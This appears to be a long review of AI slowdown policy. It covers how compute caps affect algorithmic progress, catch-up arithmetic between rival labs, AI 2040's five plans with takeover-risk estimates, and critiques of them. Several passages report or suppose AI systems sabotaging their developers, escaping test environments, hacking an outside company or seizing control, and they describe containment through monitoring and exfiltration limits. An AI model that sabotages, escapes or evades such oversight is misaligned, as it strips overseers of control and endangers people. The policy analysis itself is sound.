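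Under the second model, a cap on training runs meant to slow AI could speed up the search for better algorithms. The experiments that matter in this model are those near the frontier, and the number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. If a rule capped the size of training runs but let companies keep buying chips, their research compute would grow while the compute of a frontier run stayed fixed, so they could run more of these experiments. The capped models would benefit from only some of the better algorithms, however.

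Barnett catalogued how much compute past algorithmic discoveries took. About half the methods would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023) or more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute spent on a typical discovery has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would matter more each year. The catalogue also counts only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failures and most of the later full-scale tests.

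It also counts every method equally, though some matter far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale, and they estimated that the methods they hadn't tested also gave less than a tenfold gain.

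Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times as much to reach a better one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from small experiments to attribute 88% of the gains they can account for to the transformer and to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. This is a long extrapolation, because the models they trained had at most 29 million parameters, while current systems have billions or more.

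A University of Chicago team came to a similar view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, finding that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But according to Barnett, the original transformer paper used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Under a strict cap, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they couldn't have benefited fully from it or known how good it was. So researchers under a compute limit may still be able to discover methods whose benefits arrive only when somebody lifts the limit.

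Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research and that ideas get harder to find. Each further improvement then needs more compute than the last, so algorithms improve steadily only while compute keeps growing. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress slows towards zero, whereas under the half-and-half accounting it continues at full speed.

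Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human a month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay for such tasks is seven years, because the milestone is further off and so more of the wait falls in the slow period. As a test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share algorithms. Time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute. This supports the link from compute to capability, but not the assumption that AI labour adds nothing to research. METR's 2026 guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against that assumption.

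At the opposite extreme, AI research could accelerate with no new compute at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked out when this would happen. The level of AI technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how much harder ideas become to find. AI adds to R in two ways. Better AI can do a larger share of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it does more work per unit of compute, which Tadepalli calls efficiency.

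If AIs only become more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if they only learn to do more tasks, the same compute has to cover more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for efficiency and another for the range of tasks AIs can do. Each return is the number of times that quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates on its own only if both returns are above 1.

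Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, on which published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerate, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments and training, so the 49% depends on neither holding research back. If experiments matter as much as Whitfill and Wu's second model implies, the chance of acceleration is much lower.

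A government deciding whether to freeze compute would need to know whether the freeze would slow progress to a crawl or leave it accelerating, and the evidence doesn't settle this. The work on scale makes continued acceleration look less likely at present, but that judgement is based on how human researchers worked when compute was plentiful. Companies short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and look for methods that need less of it.

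### How long a lead lasts

A company deciding whether to slow down also has to consider how soon a rival would catch up. Suppose the leader is D years of progress ahead, where one year of progress is what human researchers alone would achieve in a year. If the leader runs at speed b and the follower at a higher speed c, the gap shrinks by c − b years of progress each calendar year. The follower draws level after:

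D ÷ (c − b) years

As an illustration, a follower might progress at 25 times human speed and need two months to reach the leader's current position. The gap D between them would then be 25 × 2/12, or about 4.2 years of progress at human speed.

| What the leader does | Leader's speed | Follower draws level after |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0 | 2 months |
| Slows down | 15 | 5 months |
| Slows down | 20 | 10 months |
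| Steps back 2 years of progress, then slows down | 20 | 5 months |
| Steps back 3.3 years of progress, then slows down | 20 | 2 months |
| Matches the follower | 25 | Never |

If the leader pauses, the follower catches up in exactly the time it was behind. If the leader slows to 20 instead, catching up takes five times as long, because the follower gains only the difference between their speeds. Counting normal compute growth on both sides hardly changes this. Under the half-and-half accounting, the leader's speed becomes 10.5 and the follower's 13, and the lead lasts a little over ten months.

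Stepping back to a weaker model reduces D immediately. In the scenario, DeepCent draws level about two months after the vote. With the speeds used here, that would take a step back of about 3.3 of the 4.2 years, and the slower pace afterwards would account for the rest. Replacing Agent-4, as the safety team requested, therefore reduced D much more than working more slowly with it would have, though working slowly with a model that might be sabotaging them wouldn't have solved their problem.

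The ten-month figure also depends on the follower's speed staying at 25, but that speed will rise if the follower keeps improving its AI researchers. If it rises steadily from 25 to 50 over three months while the leader stays at 20, the follower catches up in just under three months.

The starting gap is also uncertain, because "two months behind" can mean either that the follower needs two months to reach the leader's current position, as above, or that the leader was where the follower is two months ago. In August 2027 DeepCent has a progress multiplier of 10 and is two months behind. Its gap is 1.7 years of progress on the first meaning and closer to 3 on the second, because OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months. If the second meaning is correct, a leader using the first figure would underestimate how long it could be careful without losing its lead.

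### What can undo a slowdown

According to the overhang argument, a slowdown may store up progress instead of preventing it. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but chip factories keep working. If the stock of chips grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does now, it will be 16 times as large when the ban ends. If researchers also improve algorithms threefold a year, each chip will do 9 times as much. The first company to train a model after the ban could then use 144 times the effective compute of the last model before it, and two years of capability gains would arrive in a single run. People would have less time to notice problems at each level of capability than they would have had without the pause.

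Critics answer that a ban on large training runs would remove much of the reason to buy chips, so the stock would grow more slowly. That depends on what the ban still permits. The agreement described in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lets companies keep running existing models, and a growing number of users would keep chip factories busy. But it sends every new chip to a monitored data centre, so governments would at least know how large a jump the accumulated chips would allow when the ban ended.

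Even with a full stock of chips, the jump would probably be smaller than calculated. Methods that look good in small tests can fail in large ones. AI companies found this with an early rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models used to derive the rule. After the pause, a company would have two years of methods that nobody had tried at full size. The jump would take the company no further than it would have gone without the pause, so the pause would still provide two extra years. The argument is strongest against a pause in which nobody uses those years to make the next models safer.

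Better algorithms can also undo a limit while it is still in force, because they reduce the hardware that a dangerous model needs. Published estimates of the annual reduction run from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and governments can't reliably find clusters of 100, algorithms would close that thousandfold gap in a little over six years at 3-fold a year, or in about twenty months at 60-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it could take longer. The gains they could account for at small scale came to less than 100-fold over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take more than sixteen years. Their experiments were far smaller than even a 100-chip cluster could run, though, so the annual gain at that scale is probably higher.

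For this reason Barnett thinks that any limit lasting more than a few months also needs restrictions on research, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting many of them unnoticed for a secret programme. Tracking researchers would work much less well once AI systems could do the research. A model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model exists, slowing down therefore means watching small data centres and not only large ones.

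A final way to get around a limit is to hide compute. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse inspectors access to military data centres. AI 2027 assumes that a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous compute does research "roughly 5% as fast". This matches Tadepalli's equation when λ is 1, meaning researchers never duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, cutting research output to 5% cuts the speed only to about 22%, because most of the lost work is duplicated.

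How much speed a project keeps after losing most of its compute matters if everyone else has stopped. Suppose a project making 25 years of progress per year continues in secret with 5% of its compute, 4.2 years of progress behind a leader that pauses. It needs more than three years to catch up if it keeps 5% of its old speed, but only about nine months if it keeps 22%. *AI 2040* models covert projects in more detail, but this simpler calculation also suggests that a complete halt depends heavily on finding nearly all the chips. If the leader slows to 10 years of progress per year instead of stopping, the hidden project never catches up at either speed. That supports the scenario's claim that small secret data centres can't compete with large monitored ones, even when the large ones run weaker and safer AIs.

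## AI 2040: five plans and a negotiated pace

The slowdown in *AI 2027* lasts only about three months, because OpenBrain slows down alone with DeepCent close behind. In the group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, the United States and China slow down together. Thomas Larsen led the work and had the final say on its content, writing with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements, that *AI 2040: Plan A* both recommends policies and predicts their effects. A reader can doubt that any American president would choose Plan A and still take seriously its predictions about what would follow if one did.

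### The choice in 2029

In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The unnamed winner carries out the AI policy they campaigned on. Kokotajlo described the options to the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 as a flowchart. The first question is whether America should race to get through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, before China does. A president who wants to race, or sees no way to avoid it, can choose Plan B, C or D. One who refuses can seek a deal with China through Plan A or Plan S.

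In *AI 2027*, ten committee members react to evidence about one suspicious model. In *AI 2040*, the president sets national policy about a year before AI can take over the companies' coding. The decision follows a series of alarming episodes, but no single incident forces it.

| Plan | Who must agree | Takeoff | Superintelligence arrives | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
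| D: race at nearly full speed | No one | 1 year | Early 2031 | 25% |
| C: spend some of the lead on safety | The leading American company | 1.1 years | No date given | 40% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | The US government | 1.5 years | No date given | 45% |
| B: sabotage China's programme | The US government and its allies | 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | No date given | 50% |
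| A: verified slowdown | The US and China, then most other countries | 6 years | 2040 | 72% |
| S: halt indefinitely | The US and China, then nearly every country with AI chips | Not estimated | No date given | Not estimated |

The takeoff lengths and chances are Lifland's medians, and they assume that the government attempts each plan from early 2029. Takeoff is the time from an automated coder to an AI capable of seizing control. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is better than B, C and D. If the automated coder arrived in early 2030 under every plan, an AI capable of seizing control would follow in the first half of 2031 under C, in 2032 or 2033 under B, and in 2036 under A. The Plan A date is four years before superintelligence arrives in the story, but the two dates mark different milestones, and Lifland's median presumably includes attempts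 that go less smoothly than the scenario's.

The AI Futures Project's announcement says superintelligence would have come in 2030 under Plan D, a date Kokotajlo repeated to Lawfare, but the plan's detailed timeline puts it in early 2031. In that timeline, AI takes over AI research in 2030, with an automated coder early in the year and an AI better than top experts at almost everything late in the year. Superintelligence follows a few months later, when software research runs 10,000 times faster than today. Plan A therefore delays superintelligence by about nine years. Larsen's median for full automation was 2030 when the project began, but Kokotajlo expects faster progress.

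For Plan D, *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*. In Plan C, the president first spends a year seeking a deal, but China insists on checking compliance itself and America won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company then reluctantly pauses until its competitors catch up. The companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still outpace China, and the story joins the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* gives its authors' estimates of the risk of a takeover in Plan C, which range from 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Larsen and Kokotajlo), with Halstead at a third and Lifland and Dean at about half. Much of the disagreement is over whether a few months are enough to align an AI.

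In Plan B the president merges the leading American companies into one project and sabotages China's. The rivalry moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president faces a choice between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war. The authors think Plan B could gain more time than Plan C, but they fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

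Plan S is a pause with no set end. Governments ban research into better algorithms and check that existing chips aren't training new models, while people keep using the models they have. Secret projects appear, but scientists come to view AI research the way they view human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

### Where the letters come from

Nine months earlier, Greenblatt (2025) had published a similar scale in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which orders five plans, A to E, by how much political will each needs. In Plan D, only a small team inside an AI company is trying to reduce the risk, and it uses its limited compute to prepare to hand research over to AIs as safely as it can. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, so the best use of effort is to build political will. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising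 to 75% under Plan E.

*AI 2040* almost certainly took its lettering from Greenblatt's scale. Greenblatt is one of its authors, the order is the same, and its supplement uses "Plan E" for a race that spends less than 1% of resources on safety. But Greenblatt's letters describe how much support safety work has, while those in *AI 2040* describe policies that a president can choose. Greenblatt also concluded that people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D, while *AI 2040* argues for Plan A. *AI 2040* puts the risk of a takeover under its Plan A at 19% to 30%, compared with Greenblatt's 7%.

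### How the deal works

China accepts the American offer in 2029 because its leaders worry about job losses, unrest, rogue AI, and what America might do with a superintelligence. China is also losing the AI race, and as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an enforced tie benefits the side that is behind. The two governments still distrust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

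The governments start by finding the chips. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, beginning with companies that hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators can't trace about 1% of sales to a final location, because smugglers kept no records and some chips went to scrap. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest. New chips are easier to follow, since only a few factories can make them.

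Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto notes that in the scenario's text, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. All new training stops during the count, though companies may keep running existing models.

Research resumes in 2030 inside data centres that both countries inspect. Some of these centres only serve customers. Their chips exchange data too slowly for efficient training, and customers' conversations stay private. The others do research and training, and everything that happens in them becomes public. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

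Publishing all research lets outside scientists spot dangerous training methods and makes it hard for a company to build hidden loyalties into a model. It also lets companies in other countries catch up. AI 2040 favors this because it treats a monopoly on AI as almost as worrying as losing control of it. Publication also reduces what a company gains from a better algorithm, since its rivals can read about it.

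The two countries also agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Most progress under the ceiling comes from larger training runs, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. *AI 2027* attributes half of AI progress to compute and half to better algorithms. Plan A lets the first half continue and holds back the second. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s.

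In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. The authors chose that level because they think people could still contain such an AI without fully trusting it. So little data can leave the data centres that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for misbehaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. The AIs spend the following years on alignment research, and regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence in 2040. Alexander says the date is partly a storytelling choice, and that the countries should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs ask them to. Plan A is therefore a pause in 2029, a slowdown until 2035 and another pause until about 2040.

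Life in the scenario still changes quickly. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thought growth that fast was close to science fantasy, according to Hamamoto's summary of his review.

The last part of the deal, "mutually assured compute destruction", is a plan for what happens if the deal collapses. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Each side also holds kill switches for the other's new machines. If the deal fails, both lose the compute they have added since it began and keep the chips they had before.

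### Why not go slower

Alexander gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. First, treaties lapse. The American–Russian arms treaties START and New START held for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, training a dangerous AI takes less hardware over time, until a university's computers could do it and inspections stop working. Third, a secret AI project that breaks the deal gets closer to superintelligence every year. Alexander adds that delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

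The treaty argument is also why the authors prefer Plan A to Plan S. They are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better, partly because a simple ban is harder to bungle. But they expect even a well-run ban to collapse within about a decade, after years in which alignment researchers had only weak AIs to study. Someone who expects the ban to last, or who thinks alignment will take many decades, has good reason to choose Plan S. The two precedents don't settle how long a ban would last, since one lasted more than ten times as long as the other.

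Alexander reports that a covert Chinese project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, an estimate based on compute. In the scenario's branch on Chinese cheating, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the project has about 1/200 of the research compute. One reader calculated that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044 and asked why one year of work should take more than ten.

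The answer depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times the compute might make research three times faster. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who reviewed a draft of the plan, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that it would be five times faster. The table applies both figures to a race that would take one year with the compute of 2030. The 3% column corresponds to hiding 1.5% of all chips and using all the hidden chips for research.

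| Effect of ten times the compute | Covert project with 3% of research compute | Covert project with 0.5% | Race if the deal fails in 2033, with 100 times the compute | Race if it fails in 2040, with 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research 3 times faster | 5 years | 13 years | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| Research 5 times faster | 12 years | 41 years | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

The first row gives roughly the reader's date for the 500,000-chip project. But at that rate a project with 1.5% of all chips would need only five years, half of Alexander's decade. If research depends heavily on compute, covert projects are slow but a broken deal leads to a very fast race. Less dependence on compute would slow the race but make cheating more dangerous.

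The estimate also assumes that few useful algorithms leak to the covert project and that the deal begins a year before the automated coder. Covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began later. The AI Futures Project gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's compute that China could divert without America getting clear evidence, assuming competent American enforcement.

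### Objections and replies

In Plan A, America "makes only good choices", in Alexander's words, while every other country behaves as it would in reality and tries to thwart America when that is in its interest. Kokotajlo defends the assumption as a way to test the plan. Many proposals turn out not to work when someone writes out in detail how they would succeed, so the authors did this with their own first. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to readers who say the plan will never happen, and tells them to find an alternative.

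That is a fair answer to people who are merely pessimistic, but the assumption also hides a bargaining problem. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the features that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. The compute figures support Friedman's argument, since America has 80% of the world's compute and China 8% before the deal, and by 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%. Inspectors' ability to verify that split wouldn't make Congress accept it.

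A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies. It has the legal powers, voters dislike the companies, and the simplest drastic promise may win an election. The reader doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The scenario does include a form of seizure in Plan B, where the president merges the companies. Kokotajlo's answer to the danger is to spread advanced AI across several countries, because if all the companies are in one country, its president could nationalise them and gain a monopoly. That wouldn't help in 2029, when nearly all the companies are American.

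The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. An author of the plan replied that the team had debated this and chosen to let countries handle disputes case by case, and that this would still be a large improvement on the present.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post on the forum LessWrong imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, after which its model seems slightly smarter. American regulators, who are also handling complaints about bias and about fish near an ocean data centre, take months to react, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the method. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold this way, and thought the companies most willing to skirt the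 rules would gain an advantage. Good AI assistants might help the regulators, but the example plausibly shows how a ceiling could rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

The same commenter proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, with governments destroying many of the existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. If the deal then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in a world full of monitored data centres and could be decisive in a world without them. The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project, that chips wear out after about five years, and that a secret superintelligence would have more to seize in Plan A, with its robots and huge data centres. The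 author didn't think the answer was obvious either way.

Open research worries people who expect superintelligence to need little compute. One commenter wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, as governments once did for radar, because someone might publish an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. Another asked what would keep the deal stable if both governments knew such an algorithm and could run it in secret. The authors reply that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though they are open to stricter rules if there is political support. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that need little compute have been rare, though researchers have so far had plenty of compute.

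Davidson's critique, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, concerns the overhang that Plan A would build up. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and companies publish methods that regulators then forbid them to use. A cheat could adopt all of these methods at once. Assuming that each tenfold rise in compute makes AI progress five times faster, Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion would take two weeks in 2033, and as little as a day in 2040, instead of a year. A commenter objected that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a company has, which makes the 600-fold speed-up behind the 2040 estimate doubtful. But a race lasting a few weeks would still be dangerous.

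The kill switches are meant to prevent such a race, but Davidson doubts that a government would use them. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, whereas here the side that discovers cheating has to strike, knowing that it will lose its own new data centres too. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. If both sides had only their old chips, China's compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth, so Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to hesitate. A delay of a few days could be enough for the cheat to win. Kokotajlo regards the switches as a fail-safe, since frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres.

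Davidson would do the opposite, having governments stop adding compute and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, they could still add chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres after building them. But better software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and smaller models may need forms of reasoning that people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. In a reply, the AI Futures Project includes a version that limits compute among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

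Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but the case for it depends heavily on how dangerous the default path is. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster would do little extra harm. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction was about 10%, the chips that Plan A accumulates could make matters much worse.

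### The authors' odds and later revisions

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Hamamoto found a range of 3% to 15% in the scenario's supplement, where five authors gave estimates. All five considered Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%. Kokotajlo revised his odds after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked an outside company. Lawfare reports that he raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20%.

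Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if governments adopted Plan A, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which amounts to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". That is lower than the supplement's 19% to 30% risk of a takeover, perhaps because the supplement allows for clumsier attempts at the plan. AI 2040 still presents Plan A as worth promoting, though it is unlikely and risky. By Lifland's medians, every ten percentage points of probability that move from Plan D to Plan A reduce the chance of an AI takeover by nearly five points.

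Kokotajlo's main regret about the scenario is that almost nothing important happens until America and China make their deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms, so slowing American companies would slow China too. Kokotajlo also concedes that Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, may be right that talk of a race with China reinforces the race.

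In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for domestic rules. Governments could pause improvements to the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. They could require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on open safety work. They could allow only models at least nine months old to automate AI research, or have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research and suggested cutting that to about 10%. A fivefold cut would make research about half as fast by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, or a third as fast by the estimate that Davidson cites.

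## How other scenario sets handle the choice of pace

In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, AI improves at different speeds in different endings because people make different choices. In other scenario sets, the speed differs because compute or data runs short, so people don't choose the slowdown. Readers therefore need to know why the pace differs within a scenario set before drawing a lesson from it about slowing down.

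The sets examined here fall into three kinds. In a decision set, the scenarios differ in what governments or companies choose, and fast technical progress is available to anyone who wants it. In a technology set, the scenarios differ in the supply of compute, data and new ideas, and policy hardly affects pace. A mixed set contains both kinds of scenario.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a decision set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, contains a technology set. CFG's set is mixed. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, belongs with the OECD's set because nobody in its five stories chooses to slow AI down, although cooperation between countries is one of the factors that vary.

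| Set | Date | How the authors built it | Stories | What sets the pace | Does anyone choose a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A narrative written period by period, with role-played exercises | 2 endings | A committee's vote, then compute | Yes, for about three months |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | A narrative with estimates for rival plans | 5 plans | The American president's choice and China's answer | Yes, for about a decade |
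| Barnett and Scher (MIRI) | May 2025 | Four strategies, partly from other people's proposals, compared by judgement | 4 | How governments respond to advanced AI | Yes, in one story; in another, rivals force it on each other |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | February 2026 | Literature review, expert interviews, foresight methods and trend extrapolation | 4, plus 8 variants | Technical limits, investment and new algorithms | No, though the authors mention policy as another possible cause |
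| Government Office for Science (UK) | June 2026 | Expert workshops and systematic combination of factors | 5 | Compute, data, model design and war | No |
| CFG | Content up to April 2025 | Systematic combination of nine factors, revised with 20 experts | 5, with 2 endings each | Technical limits, funding, war and reactions to an accident | Yes, in one story |

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025), from the American research institute RAND, presents eight stories that are mainly about who controls artificial general intelligence. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In one, there are many developers and America's rivals benefit, and in another there are few and America benefits. Only the third, "The Corked Bottle", in which the world halts development after a large-scale AI malfunction, concerns pace.

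### Four responses by governments

Barnett and Scher's paper is a research agenda that uses its four scenarios to organise about 400 open questions. They drew the idea of an American national project from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The mutual sabotage scenario resembles an earlier proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios, each with a different way of setting the pace. Under light-touch regulation, governments let the companies set it, and the companies race one another. In the national project, the American government races to build superintelligence before its rivals and then uses its advantage to shut their projects down. Under the threat of sabotage, countries watch one another's projects and threaten to wreck any that go too far. In the halt, countries first build what Barnett and Scher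 call an off switch, the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and later use it.

Barnett and Scher describe a halt with up to three stages. If an emergency sets it off, such as an AI escaping from its developers, governments first deal with the immediate danger. Next comes a pause of months to years to prepare a moratorium, which could last for decades, until researchers can show that continuing is safe. America could begin alone if it is far enough ahead, but with a small lead it would need China to stop at the same time. Barnett and Scher also expect countries to move between scenarios. A country that raced early on through a national project might find that strategy too dangerous and halt.

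The sabotage scenario doesn't fit neatly into a choice between slowing down and racing, because each country would prefer to go faster but holds back to avoid being attacked by its rivals. This restraint lasts only while countries can monitor one another's projects and can strike before a rival gains a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think both are probably easy today, when training an advanced model takes thousands of chips. Better algorithms could make both harder by shrinking the projects that spies have to find.

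Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, rate each scenario as low, middling or high on four risks. The halt rates low for loss of control, misuse and war, and middling for locking the world into a bad political order. The national project rates high on everything except misuse. These ratings seem to assume the halt holds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but a halt that failed halfway, with secret projects still running, wouldn't be low on loss of control. Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040*, by contrast, cover attempts at each plan, and even the favoured Plan A leaves a 28% chance of an AI takeover. Part of the halt's advantage in Barnett and Scher's ratings may therefore come from how they define it. They also openly favour the halt and call the other three scenarios "reckless and dangerous".

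The four stories take fast progress more or less for granted. Their background claims include that AI will far surpass human experts on the default path, and that systems able to cause a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. Technical limits come up mainly in a list of problems for the national project, which might have to overcome shortages of hardware or software ideas. AI does not stop improving by itself in any of the stories.

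### Slowdowns that nobody chooses

The OECD's four scenarios, by Hobbs and colleagues, are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. AI stops improving only in the first. They rate AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, using a scale where 5 is roughly human level. Systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and in Progress Stalls the systems of 2030 still do.

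The team also used METR's time horizons to extrapolate how long a task AI can finish. In the stalled scenario, models reach twice the task length they could manage when the team made its estimates, then stop improving, so in 2030 they can finish four-hour software tasks. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than before, and models can finish two-day tasks by 2030. The stalled figure was out of date by the month of publication. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's measure had reached 12 hours by February 2026. The Office's own slowest scenarios assume AI substantially better than today's.

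Hobbs and colleagues attribute the stall mainly to technical causes: larger models stop bringing gains, companies can't find enough compute and data, or no invention as important as the transformer comes along. They add that the same scenario could arise if investment collapsed, the public became wary, or policy stalled development "deliberately or unintentionally". They don't describe governments reacting to a stall by changing its course. Elsewhere they give the small example of a data centre project in Chile that stopped temporarily because of public concerns about its water use.

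Their historical comparisons also concern technical limits. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, partly because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed once researchers had found the drugs that were easy to find with existing methods. Economics and regulation also limited aircraft speeds, though a graph of those speeds doesn't show by how much. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976, three years after American regulators had banned civil supersonic flight over land.

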